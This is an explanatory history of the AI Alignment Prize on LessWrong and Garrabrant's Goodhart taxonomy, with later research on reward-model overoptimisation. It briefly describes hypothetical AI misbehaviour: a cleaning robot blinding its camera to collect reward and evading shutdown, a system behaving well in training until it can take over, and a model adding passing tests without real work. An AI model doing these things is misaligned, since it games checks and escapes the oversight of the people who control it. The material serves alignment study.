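# The AI Alignment Prize on LessWrong, 2017 to 2019

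## Alignment research and its funding in 2017

The AI Alignment Prize paid people for publicly posted writing on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or humanity intend. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev organized it on the discussion site LessWrong, with money from Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI. It ran for four rounds between November 2017 and January 2019, and ended after participation dropped from one round to the next.

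In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (2017), Mowshowitz and Slepnev offered a total of $5,000 for the first round and said that no organisation was backing them. They wanted new technical, philosophical or strategic ideas about AI smarter than humans, and excluded work on the dangers of the machine learning systems of the time. The sum was small for a problem they thought vital to humanity, but the field was also tiny.

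### The alignment problem

Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, illustrated the problem with a hypothetical drug company that sets its algorithms the goal of reducing the incidence of cancer. They produce a compound that prevents cancer very well in early tests, and within some years people everywhere take it. Then a molecular clock inside the compound releases a toxin that kills everyone with a trace of it in their body. This is the most effective way to bring the cancer rate down to zero, because people who die early enough never develop cancer. The compound has to be a useful drug because the plan only works if the whole population takes it.

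In Wiblin's story, which he meant to be highly simplified, nothing malfunctions. The owners specified a goal but left out the requirement that the patients stay alive. In more ordinary cases, the problem is that a machine can readily pursue what it can measure. Daniel Dewey, in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), gave the example of the money in a bank account and pointed out that most of what people care about is much harder to measure.

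Alignment researchers use terms from decision theory and machine learning, and the example of a household robot can introduce most of them. Suppose the robot's job is to keep a living-room floor clean. It has a camera, wheels, a vacuum and an arm, and a vase stands on the floor. The robot is an *agent*, a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its owner is also an agent, with preferences about how the day turns out. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number that represents how much an agent prefers it. Suppose the owner's utility function adds one point for every minute the floor is clean and subtracts twenty if the vase breaks.

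The robot has no access to that function. After each action, it receives a *reward*, a number that training teaches it to increase. The designers chose a reward of 1 for every minute in which the camera picture shows no dirt. The picture is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for their actual goal.

A *policy* is the robot's rule for picking an action in each situation, for instance "if dirt is in view, take the shortest way to it and vacuum; otherwise wait". To compare policies, researchers often model the set-up as a *Markov decision process*, which has states (where the robot and the dirt are, and whether the vase is whole), actions, rewards, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the robot got there.

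If there is dirt on the far side of the vase, the robot can clean it up in one minute by going the short way, with a one in ten chance of knocking the vase over, or in two minutes by going the long way, which is safe. Over ten minutes, the short way leaves nine clean minutes and earns a reward of 9, while the long way earns 8, so training on reward favours the short way. But the owner counts a broken vase as a loss of 20, so for the owner the short way is worth 9 − (0.1 × 20) = 7 on average, and the long way 8. The broken vase is a *side effect*, a change an agent makes to the world that its task did not call for, and the designers gave the robot no reason to avoid it. They could add the vase to the reward, but the robot would still have no reason to avoid harming the cat.

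The robot could also follow worse policies. If it drops a cloth over its own lens, the picture shows no dirt, and the robot keeps collecting reward without cleaning. This is *reward corruption*, a gap between the reward an agent receives and the reward its designers intended. The robot also collects no reward while it is off, so it earns more by staying out of its owner's reach than by holding still to be switched off. The designers would have to build in *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let its overseers correct it or shut it down.

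In 2017, no one knew how hard any of this would be with a machine far more capable than a vacuum cleaner. Some people Dewey had talked to expected AI developers to solve such problems along the way, because useful products would require it. Others told him that many problems were unsolved and that no one knew how to approach them. He thought most AI researchers were somewhere in the middle.

### Who worked on it, and who paid

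Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* reports a later estimate by Benjamin Todd, also of 80,000 Hours, that there were about 30 researchers in 2017. Both estimates may be right, since the count depends largely on whether it includes people who work on policy or strategy, or who work on the subject part-time. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers by 2025.

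Spending on AI safety was growing faster than the number of people working on it. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates spending at $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at two institutes, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. It forecasts $10.5 million for 2017, which its author called "a very loose guess". Wiblin put the 2017 figure at $9 million, and spending on speeding AI up at more than a hundred times as much. Part of the growth in safety spending came from higher salaries. The AI Impacts estimate assumes $300,000 a year for each researcher at a company, so when someone left a non-profit for DeepMind or OpenAI, estimated spending on safety rose even if they kept doing the same work.

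The largest research group was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that worked on the mathematics of idealised agents. According to AI Impacts, it had seven research fellows at the end of 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was the main centre for research on long-run strategy and also did some technical work. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them new, and OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, had about one. The counts for DeepMind and OpenAI rest on hearsay about hiring and were a year old when the prize opened. The Foundational Research Institute, a smaller group concerned about extreme suffering in the far future, employed people who wrote about how AI systems should make decisions.

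Nearly all of these people were paid by institutions, which were funded by companies, donations or large grants. Dewey ran the AI programme at the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation that had become one of the field's major funders. In his talk he described big grants to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal. Students were funded through their professors, though a fellowship for doctoral students was on the way. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, MIRI received donations from people made newly rich by that year's cryptocurrency boom. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled money from smaller donors, also launched in 2017. By December it had made one fairly small grant related to AI safety and still held 96 per cent of its money.

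Little of this helped people who had a good idea but no employer in the field. Wiblin described "a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers". If he was right, another $5,000, roughly a two-thousandth of the year's spending, would make little difference as funding, but it could help the field find people.

Some of those people were already writing in public, because much of the discussion took place in blog posts. MIRI counted posts on its forum among its main achievements of 2017, and a donor who judged MIRI only by its published papers would have thought it had a poor year. Christiano set out most of his ideas on a blog. Posts were quick to write and easy to answer, but hard for an outsider to assess, because they had not been refereed and many described work in progress.

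### LessWrong and the organisers

LessWrong, which hosted the prize, is a community blog and forum about human rationality. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and others started in 2006. Yudkowsky, who also worked at MIRI, moved to the new site in 2009 and seeded it with a long series of daily essays, as *A brief history of LessWrong* recounts. Anyone could post, with or without credentials. Activity fell so far in 2015 and 2016 that some people declared the site dead. In 2017 a team led by Oliver Habryka took it over and rebuilt the software from scratch.

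The new version opened for public testing on 20 September 2017, at a temporary address. *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* explains that users would vote on whether it should replace the old site, and that if they voted no, the team would probably turn LessWrong into an archive. Mowshowitz and Slepnev launched their prize six weeks later, while the new site was still on trial. This probably suited both sides, since the prize needed readers and the site needed good posts. In their *Announcement* of the last winners, Mowshowitz and Slepnev thanked Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace for their help.

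Neither organiser was acting for a research institute. Mowshowitz wrote his own blog and reposted from it to LessWrong. Slepnev used the username cousin_it, and LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists him under that name as the author of several prize announcements. Both organisers also served as judges.

Christiano, who paid for the prize, was an accomplished technical researcher who had come into the field partly by writing independently. Wiblin writes that Christiano was an outstanding mathematics student who moved to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, did research in learning theory and wrote about safety on his own until OpenAI offered him a job. In 2017 he was the first author of a joint OpenAI and DeepMind paper in which people rated an AI system's behaviour and the system learned from the ratings. Dewey thought this was a really promising direction.

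He had also been trying out ways of paying for finished work. *$10k of experimental EA funding* (Christiano and Grace, 2015) announced that he and Katja Grace would spend $10,000 over the year, in ten rounds of $1,000, on projects that people had already completed. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources.) In exchange, they received a "certificate of impact", which stood for a share of the good that the project had done. Sellers named an asking price and were supposed to accept an offer only if they would be willing to undo the project's benefits for that sum. This condition was meant to get an honest price from people who had done the work for its own sake and would otherwise take any offer. An auction then set the awards.

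The first round received eight submissions, including research, translation, teaching and party planning. The Impact Purchase's *Impact purchase first round results* (2015) warns that the buyers had judged them quickly and roughly. Ben Kuhn sold half of the impact of his review of the research on donation matching. In *Explaining impact purchases*, he described the deal as ordinary funding, except that the money comes after the work. Christiano and Grace (2015), reviewing the first half of the experiment in *Rounds 1 – 5*, wrote about difficulties including judging accurately, avoiding bias and getting people to take part.

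By August 2017 Christiano was also giving conventional grants. In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) planned to spend about $120,000 that year on independent researchers, at $10,000 for a month of full-time work, and had already allocated $70,000. An application could be as short as a paragraph. He also kept the older idea of buying credit for finished work as an option. In his example, Alice gets $60,000 for six months, and he afterwards decides that he would have been willing to pay $300,000 for her results. She can then sell him 30 per cent of the credit for $90,000 and continue for another six months. If he had valued the results at $100,000, she might prefer to keep the credit and stop. One of his reasons for tracking credit this way was to "facilitate more effective prizes in the future". The AI Alignment Prize opened about three months later.

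### Prizes and grants

A grant funder pays on the basis of a proposal and loses the money if nothing comes of it, whereas a prize puts that risk on the researcher. Suppose someone spent a month on an entry for the first round and had a one in ten chance of winning the minimum first prize of $2,500. They would earn $250 on average, compared with $10,000 for a month on one of Christiano's grants. The odds are invented, but no plausible odds would close the gap. A prize of this size suits people who already have an income or a half-finished draft, and is of little use to anyone who would have to leave a job to do the research.

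It also leaves the funder worried that the winners might have posted the same essays without being paid. A funder hopes a prize will produce *counterfactual work*, meaning work that nobody would have done, or not so soon, without the prize.

Paying after the work is done lets judges read the finished work instead of guessing from a proposal, which helps most when they don't know the applicants. The drawback is that someone has to fund the work in the meantime. Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Projections vs. Evaluations*, acknowledged this problem with their own scheme and suggested that successful small projects could grow step by step, or that the people doing the work or other interested donors could put up the money first.

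History gives some support to both prizes and grants. Prizes were a common way to reward innovation in the 1700s, but grants later displaced them. In *Prizes versus Grants*, Robin Hanson, the economist who had helped to start Overcoming Bias, quotes a New York Times article that gives a good reason for the change, that scientists came to need expensive equipment and staff before they could discover anything. It also gives a less worthy one, that grants made life easier for officials and for the scientists who got them. Hanson found that outsiders had tended to favour prizes, while scientists with reputations preferred grants, which they could use their influence to secure. KEI's *Robin Hanson on "Why Grants Won Over Prizes in Science"* (2007) summarises his argument. *Scientific Grant Funding* (2022), a survey chapter by Pierre Azoulay and Danielle Li, judges grants likely to be the best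 way to support early-stage research, and alignment research in 2017 was at a very early stage. The equipment argument has less force here, however, because an essay on how an agent should treat its off switch needs no expensive equipment or staff.

The last difference is who picks the topic. Christiano listed twenty directions he would like to fund, and said his grants would probably go to areas he already understood, because he could evaluate those most easily. Entrants for a prize can write about whatever they like, unless the sponsor names a target. Hanson (1993) argued in *Patronizing Basic Research, Finding Consensus* that an ordinary prize must either specify an accomplishment whose value people can foresee or give the judges a lot of freedom, which can hide bias. In alignment, few accomplishments were clear enough to specify. Mowshowitz and Slepnev left the subject open, announced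 that they would judge "subjectively", and gave Christiano the final decision.

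## The rules and how they changed over four rounds

The judges would decide subjectively, so the written rules could be short, and those of November 2017 fill four brief paragraphs. Mowshowitz and Slepnev asked for novel ideas about AI alignment, written by the entrant and first published online between 3 November and 31 December. Entrants had until 9 p.m. Pacific Time on the last day to post a link in the comments under the announcement or enter by email. Entries could be any length because, as the organisers wrote, "Important ideas can be short!" They promised to award the prizes by 15 January 2018.

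The $5,000 was to be split among one to five winners, with at least $2,500 for first place, $1,000 for second and $500 for anyone else. With five winners, these minimums would have used up the full $5,000, leaving the judges nothing to distribute at their discretion. Mowshowitz and Slepnev liked more entries than the rules allowed for, so they named six winners, and the total prize money increased to accommodate them.

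The prize had no organisation behind it, which made it awkward for anyone else to contribute. After the second round, a reader asked whether there was a tax-advantaged way to help, perhaps by donating to MIRI and earmarking the money for prizes. Slepnev replied that the prize had no link to MIRI, but they might be able to work something out by email. When Mowshowitz and Slepnev announced the last winners, Christiano was still the only funder they named.

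### What counted as alignment work

Besides technical and philosophical work, the organisers wanted strategic research on related social, economic or political issues. They thought the dangers of existing machine learning systems were also understudied, but would consider work on them only if it was relevant to future AI smarter than humans. A study of a lending program that treated some applicants unfairly would therefore have been out of scope, unless perhaps it argued that the same fault would get worse in a far more capable system. The organisers also ruled out general AI research, such as a faster way to train neural networks.

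For anyone who wanted more guidance, the announcement linked to a list of topics by Christiano, which the organisers described as non-exhaustive. Caspar Oesterheld of the Foundational Research Institute noticed that the list did not include decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, but he entered two pieces on the subject and won one of the prizes. He did not enter a third because he had first uploaded it in September, though he updated it in December.

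Other people asked about cases that the rules did not cover, and the answers stayed in the comments. The organisers said that a paper could qualify if it argued that alignment was a smaller problem than people thought, even for a reason that would not help to solve it. They let groups enter, although the rules said "written by you". They set no limit on the number of ideas a person could submit, but nobody could win more than once in the round. One commenter regretted publishing a relevant post a few days too early, and learned that an expanded version would be eligible. Another wanted to keep improving an essay after the deadline, and an organiser asked for a frozen copy, to be fair to the other contestants.

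### Questions and warnings from readers

Early in the first round, one of the organisers asked readers how to get more people to enter. The user whpearson suggested posting in the open threads of the blog Slate Star Codex and the Effective Altruism Forum, and asking the LessWrong team which sites visitors to the announcement came from. Someone offered the visitor data, and Slepnev asked for it. Another reader offered to post the announcement in Facebook groups, and the organisers agreed.

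whpearson also had a suggestion about the brief. The organisers could imagine that they had run the contest before, and link to existing articles that would have made the shortlist. The examples would have to be varied, or the entries might all cluster around the same few subjects.

Raemon, who worked on the LessWrong site, agreed with most of this and feared that the prize would "quietly fade out of consciousness by default". Raemon thought that money would help people take on such a hard task, but that some would forget about it and others would start and not finish in time. An easy first step, Raemon suggested, was to ask people who might be interested to say so. This would commit them slightly and give the organisers a short list of people to remind, so that they would not have to pester everyone else every week. The organisers could also publish reading lists for people who almost had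 the skills to contribute, which would be useful in themselves and keep the prize in view.

Raemon also complained that the brief was vague, which made it hard to tell what kind of writing the organisers wanted and whether entering was worth the time. The link to Christiano's list was so small that Raemon had missed it at first. Examples would help, but they would not make clear whether the prize was meant for people who already did this work professionally. If professionals were going to enter, amateurs might reasonably doubt that they had anything useful to add.

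Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, also doubted whether he should enter. He wrote that alignment was his job, so perhaps it was better to encourage others to come on board. The organisers answered that they certainly did not want to exclude experts, and told him to enter. Professionals were therefore eligible, but this did nothing to reassure the amateurs, and no later round had a separate category for them. Amateurs still had some chance of winning. In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave the third prize to Armstrong and the fifth to Alex Zhu, whom they listed as unaffiliated.

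Joe Shipman, who had revived a blog after four years of inactivity to enter, pointed out that because entries had to be public, anyone who posted in the first week gave rivals seven weeks to borrow the idea, address its weak points and submit something better. A person who wanted to win should therefore wait until the last day, but the field would gain most if people posted early and others built on their work. Shipman suggested that Christiano announce extra credit in the judging for any entry that someone else later built on in a valuable way. The credit would have to be large enough to remove the penalty for posting early, but not so large that it discouraged people from building on earlier entries.

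The organisers never added such a rule to the announcements of later rounds. They did encourage early entries by offering feedback that authors could use to improve their work before the deadline. It is hard to tell how much harm the flaw did. At least three entrants in the first round published on the day of the deadline, 31 December, but people often do that anyway. Shipman's own entry went up on 12 November.

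### The later rounds

The table gives the terms that the organisers announced for each round.

| Round | Opened | Entrants had to publish between | Minimum prize pool | Minimum first prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 November 2017 | 3 November and 31 December 2017 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Two | 15 January 2018 | 15 January and 31 March 2018 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Three | 15 April 2018 | 1 January and 30 June 2018 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
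| Four | 15 July 2018 | 15 July and 31 December 2018 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

For round two the organisers kept the rules and doubled the prize pool to $10,000, because the first round had drawn more and better entries than they had hoped. They also doubled the minimums for the lower places, to $2,000 for second place and $1,000 for the rest. The new pool was still less than they had paid out in round one, and they promised to raise it again if the entries exceeded their expectations a second time.

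The brief remained as vague as before, although the organisers could now point people to the first winners as examples, which was roughly what whpearson had wanted. The winner of the first prize had written a blog post, but one reader commented under the new round's announcement that they had not realised blog posts might count and might otherwise have submitted something.

Participants in the same thread discussed whether the organisers should publish all the entries. One organiser opposed promising this, arguing that much of the prize's value came from "restricting our signal boost to only winners". Another commenter replied that clear labels would let the organisers do both, and readers could then decide what deserved attention. The organisers' view makes sense if people enter for recognition, which is worth more when fewer people get it. It also meant that losing entries got little publicity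 from the prize beyond a link in a comment thread, and those sent by email did not get a link.

The organisers did more to advertise the second round. A notice on the Effective Altruism Forum included the opening of Mowshowitz and Slepnev's announcement. Mowshowitz also published a reminder on 12 March, less than three weeks before the deadline, when entries were arriving more slowly than in the first round. Raemon had hoped to improve on general reminders like this one, but the organisers had no list of interested people to contact.

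Round three widened eligibility to anything entrants had posted since 1 January 2018, as long as they had not entered it before. Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave no reason for the change, but the date is the day after round one closed. Each of the first two rounds had accepted only work published after it opened, and the judges took two weeks to choose winners before opening the next. Under that rule, an essay posted in one of these gaps, such as on 5 January or 5 April, was too late for one round and too early for the next. The new rule made such essays eligible. It also helped people who had published during round two without hearing of the prize, and it weakened the incentive to hold work back until the next round opened.

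The rule still excluded a paper on military AI by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger. One of them had asked whether they could enter it for round two, but its preprint had gone online in December 2017, before the book it was to appear in, and the rules as worded counted only first publication.

No version of the rules required entries to have been prompted by the prize. After round two, a reader objected to an award for a long paper that had already been in progress. One of the organisers replied that the rules did not exclude such work and that they were not sure how to word an exclusion.

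For round four, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) extended the window to five and a half months because the number of entries had dropped and they thought two and a half months might be too short. The short window was probably not the main reason for the drop, since round one had been the shortest and had attracted the most entries. More time could still help someone planning a large piece of work. The longer window also made Shipman's problem worse, because an idea posted in July would now be open to rivals until the end of December.

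They also asked each participant for a single entry, possibly in several parts, instead of a list of entries on different topics. In round one an organiser had said that people could submit many ideas, and by round two some were sending three or four pieces. One entrant could not decide between four posts and asked the judges to pick the best. The new rule made entrants choose, which presumably saved the judges some reading. The judges seem to have interpreted "a single entry" loosely, as Wei Dai won a prize under the new rule for two separate posts about AI safety.

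### The gap in July 2018

Round three closed on 30 June, and round four accepted only posts published from 15 July, the day it opened. The organisers had brought back the gap between rounds that they had just removed. Under the rules as written, nothing first published between 1 and 14 July could enter either round.

GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists thirteen posts on alignment, decision theory and related subjects that appeared within three hours on 11 July, during the gap. They include posts by Daniel Filan, Eric Langlois, Abram Demski and Evan Hubinger. GreaterWrong shows scores from readers' votes of 55 for Filan's post and 58 for Demski's. Alexander Turner's *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, published on 30 June, the last possible day for round three, has a score of 30. It was one of two posts that together won second prize in that round. Votes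 are a poor guide to what the judges would have thought, but the gap did exclude work that readers valued.

The organisers may not have enforced the deadlines strictly. *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*, by Vanessa Kosoy, won first prize in round three, although GreaterWrong dates it to 4 July, four days after the deadline. Kosoy may have posted a version elsewhere in June, or the organisers may have overlooked the delay. If they overlooked it, they might also have accepted the posts from 11 July, but the people who wrote those posts could not have known this from the rules. They could still have expanded their posts and published the longer versions by December, if the organisers stood by the answer they had given in the first round.

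## Round one's first prize, on four ways a proxy fails

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, posted "Goodhart Taxonomy" on 30 December 2017, one day before the first round closed. It had been an unfinished draft until the prize came along. The post won the first prize of $5,000. It describes four ways a proxy can diverge from the goal it stands for when someone optimises the proxy.

Garrabrant started from Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The law is better known by its later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern. LessWrong's reference entry, *Goodhart's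 Law*, illustrates the law with a story about a Soviet factory that soon made large numbers of tiny, useless shoes because officials graded it on the number it produced.

The judges knew that Goodhart's law was not new. Announcing the winners, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) called it "simple to understand, impossible to forget once learned" and wrote that it applied equally to alignment and everyday life. They found the new way of breaking it down very valuable, and gave their top prize to a classification with no experiment and only a little mathematics. Garrabrant writes V for the true goal and U for the proxy.

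### Regressional

Height helps in basketball, so a coach who knows nothing else about a group of strangers should pick the tallest. But a random seven-footer (2.13 m) in his twenties would probably be worse than the best player in the world at the time, who was only 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 m). A commenter with the username Unnamed suggested this example, and Garrabrant added it to the post.

In the regressional form, the proxy is the true value plus some noise, U = V + X. Anyone who selects for a high U gets a high V, but also a high X. Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero. The expected true value of an option with proxy score u is then

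E[V | U = u] = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

The fraction is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true value. If the true value V and the noise X have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a proxy score of 3 predicts a true value of 1.5 and the other 1.5 is noise. If the noise has three times the variance of the true value, the same score predicts a true value of 0.75.

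With either amount of noise, a score of 4 still predicts a higher true value than a score of 3. Garrabrant therefore advised people facing only this problem to keep choosing the option with the highest score, and to look for proxies that track the goal more closely. If they want to know how good their choice is, they can apply the formula or check the choice against a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first proxy's. Machine learning researchers use a second proxy in this way when they hold back some data for testing.

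AI developers run into the regressional form when a language model writes a hundred answers to a question and a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer, picks one. The chosen answer is probably good, but the reward model has probably overrated it. Garrabrant considered this form the most benign of the four and the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy differs at all from the goal.

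### Extremal

Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m), would have struggled to play basketball. A pituitary disorder made him that tall, and he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. Taller players are better within the usual range of heights, but people grow far beyond that range only if something unusual has happened to their bodies. In the extremal form, a very high proxy score occurs only in situations unlike those in which people learned to trust the proxy.

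Garrabrant also gave a mathematical example. The proxy U and the goal V are correlated normal variables, but only points within a circle around the origin are possible. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, both variances are 1 and the circle has a radius of 5. At U = 3, the expected V is about 2.4, so selecting for the proxy works well. At U = 4.9, V can't exceed 1. At U = 5, the highest possible proxy score, V has to be 0, which is its average over all the points. Someone who draws more and more points, always keeping the one with the highest U, will get a higher V for a while and then lose all of that gain.

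This is worse than the regressional case, where noise makes the gains smaller but never reverses them. Here the optimiser should stop at some point, but ordinary data may not show where, because points near the edge of the circle are so rare that they hardly affect the correlation. The true value can also end up well below average, as it did for Wadlow.

Another of Garrabrant's examples was the human taste for sugar, which evolved when sugar was scarce and eating it went along with good nutrition. One reader objected that extending a rule beyond the range of the data is a different mistake from the one Goodhart described. Garrabrant agreed that not every such mistake counts, but said it does when the proxy has left its old range because people were optimising for it, as they did with sugar. His AI example was overfitting, in which a learning system fits its training data so closely that it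 does badly on new data.

He advised choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not so high that the option lies outside familiar conditions. One way to do this is *quantilization*, in which an agent picks at random from, say, the best tenth of its options instead of the very best. Another is regularization, which penalises extreme or complicated solutions.

### Causal and adversarial

In the causal form, a proxy and a goal are correlated because the goal causes the proxy, or because something else causes both, so raising the proxy some other way doesn't change the goal. For example, a person who wants to be taller might notice that basketball players are tall and take up basketball, but practising won't make them taller, because the correlation exists only because height helps people play well. The problem doesn't arise when people use the proxy only for selection, so someone looking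 for tall people would do well to look among basketball players.

Garrabrant couldn't think of a good AI example, since most AI systems of the time did not act in settings where the mistake would matter. The vacuuming robot that covers its own lens would be one, because it changes what the camera sees without cleaning the floor. The next round's first prize went to work on agents that corrupt their reward in similar ways. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives an example from programming. Tests are a sign of good code because careful developers write them, but a language model can add passing tests without doing any of the careful work.

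Garrabrant recommended choosing between existing options where possible, instead of acting on the proxy. When acting on the proxy is necessary, he advised first using statistical methods to work out what causes what and check that the proxy affects the goal.

In the adversarial form, optimising a proxy gives people with different goals a reason to make high scores coincide with what they want. Basketball teams want tall players, so aspiring professionals lie about their height. One reader found a newspaper report about a player who had told his college's sports information officer that he wanted to be seven feet tall, and had been listed at seven feet ever since. Garrabrant thought the adversarial form was the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law.

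Garrabrant's AI example was a system that behaves well in training because it is not yet powerful enough to take over. Its developers want good behaviour that lasts, but they can only observe good behaviour during training. A system with other goals has a reason to score well on this proxy until it no longer needs to. Garrabrant had few remedies to suggest. Keeping the proxy secret can work against human adversaries, but probably not against a superintelligent one. Another idea was to choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that adversaries have no room to add anything of their own. He did not think this was a good plan, and pointed out that the extremal form would still kill everyone.

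### The paper with Manheim

David Manheim, who had written about Goodhart's law before, offered in the comments to help formalize the ideas. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal but can see only a metric, and who accepts any state of the world in which the metric exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold puts more pressure on the relationship between the metric and the goal.

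They divided three of the forms further. An extremal failure can happen because the regulator's model was too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve that looks straight over the observed range. It can also happen because the relationship itself changes. For example, an instrument may underestimate the wind at speeds it was not built for, so a wind-damage model that relies on its readings fails in a storm.

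They divided the causal form into cases by where the regulator intervenes. A teacher who changes pupils' grades acts on the metric alone. One who coaches pupils in test-taking acts on a shared cause of their scores on two tests, which makes each score a worse guide to the other. A regulator who understands the world correctly may also spoil the metric by acting on that understanding. For example, someone who builds many windmills where the wind is strong may slow the wind enough to invalidate the measurements they used to choose the site.

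They split the adversarial form according to whether the regulator offers an incentive. If there is no incentive, an agent who knows which metric the regulator will use can exploit it for its own goal. An incentive may produce a "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

The paper contains little about AI. Manheim explained in a comment under Mowshowitz and colleagues' announcement that he wanted the paper to be useful to people outside the field, and that "agreement on these points proved difficult". He published the missing material under his own name in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018) and entered both pieces for the prize's second round.

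In his own post, Manheim disputed Garrabrant's advice on the causal form. He argued that people cannot infer causes well in complex systems, even with randomised trials, unless they test every combination of factors. His example was a campaign in China to kill birds that ate crops, whose planners overlooked that the birds also ate other pests. He expected AI systems to make mistakes like this after deployment and not in testing, because test designers choose simple worlds and a limited set of actions. Penalising an agent for its impact on the world probably wouldn't help, since the agent would estimate that impact using the same faulty model.

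One reader replied that a well-designed agent would understand the danger and act cautiously when the risk was high. That seems right when the agent has some reason to doubt its model, but it helps less in Manheim's hardest case, where neither the agent nor its overseers suspect that anything is wrong.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

People who worked with reward models had often seen them fail under heavy optimisation, but human ratings cost too much to measure the effect carefully. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its judgements. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

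The gold score rose and then fell. In a method called best-of-n, the researchers generated n answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest. The gain in gold score followed the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far the method has shifted the distribution of answers from the original model's. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

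They interpreted their results using the taxonomy. Noise of the kind in Garrabrant's regressional example makes the gold score climb more slowly than the proxy score, but it cannot make the gold score fall. They attributed the fall mostly to the extremal form, because optimisation produced answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. The causal form would look much like the regressional form in their data. They did not expect the adversarial form, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

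Later theory made the regressional form look less benign. The reassuring formula depends on the normal distribution, which has light tails. Fewer than one in a hundred draws that are at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. A very high total therefore usually combines a fairly high true value with a fairly large error. If the error has a heavy tail, a very high total is more likely to come from one enormous error. Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas explained in *When is Goodhart catastrophic* that, if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, strong enough selection brings the expected true value back to what it was without selection. Garrabrant's advice to choose the highest score is then wrong even when noise is the only problem.

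A common safeguard is to penalise a model for drifting from its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found that when errors in the reward are light-tailed, loosening this penalty lets true value rise without limit. But when the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

Readers of the earlier post had doubted that errors would be independent of the true value. One wrote that smiling faces usually mean happy people, but not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. Kwa and Thomas agreed that independence was a strong assumption, and said the extremal form was probably more important overall but wasn't what they had set out to model. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption. Optimising the proxy still helped when the true value and the error were both normally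 distributed and the true value varied more. But in an example with heavy-tailed errors that tended to be largest where the true value was low, optimising the proxy drove the expected true value to its minimum.

How often this happens depends on the errors that real reward models make. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that scores from widely used open models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts. In *Whether or Where?* (2026), Gui, Shao and colleagues tested best-of-n selection on 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. Selection rarely backfired, and it did so only in tasks that involved writing code.

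Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment to measure how much difference more data makes. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then had it choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

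This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only about 40 per cent with 500 times as much data. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 99.0 per cent for a plain logarithm and 57.1 per cent for a straight line. Aouad and colleagues had predicted the square-root form from a model in which someone uses noisy comparisons to pick the best of many independent draws from a normal distribution, which is very close to Garrabrant's regressional case. Their result supports using that form to describe how much a proxy can deliver at its best, but not what happens if optimisation continues past the peak.

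Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did continue in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to answer medical questions, using a weaker AI judge to mark each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and averaged 28.2 per cent over the last 200 of the 600 steps, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

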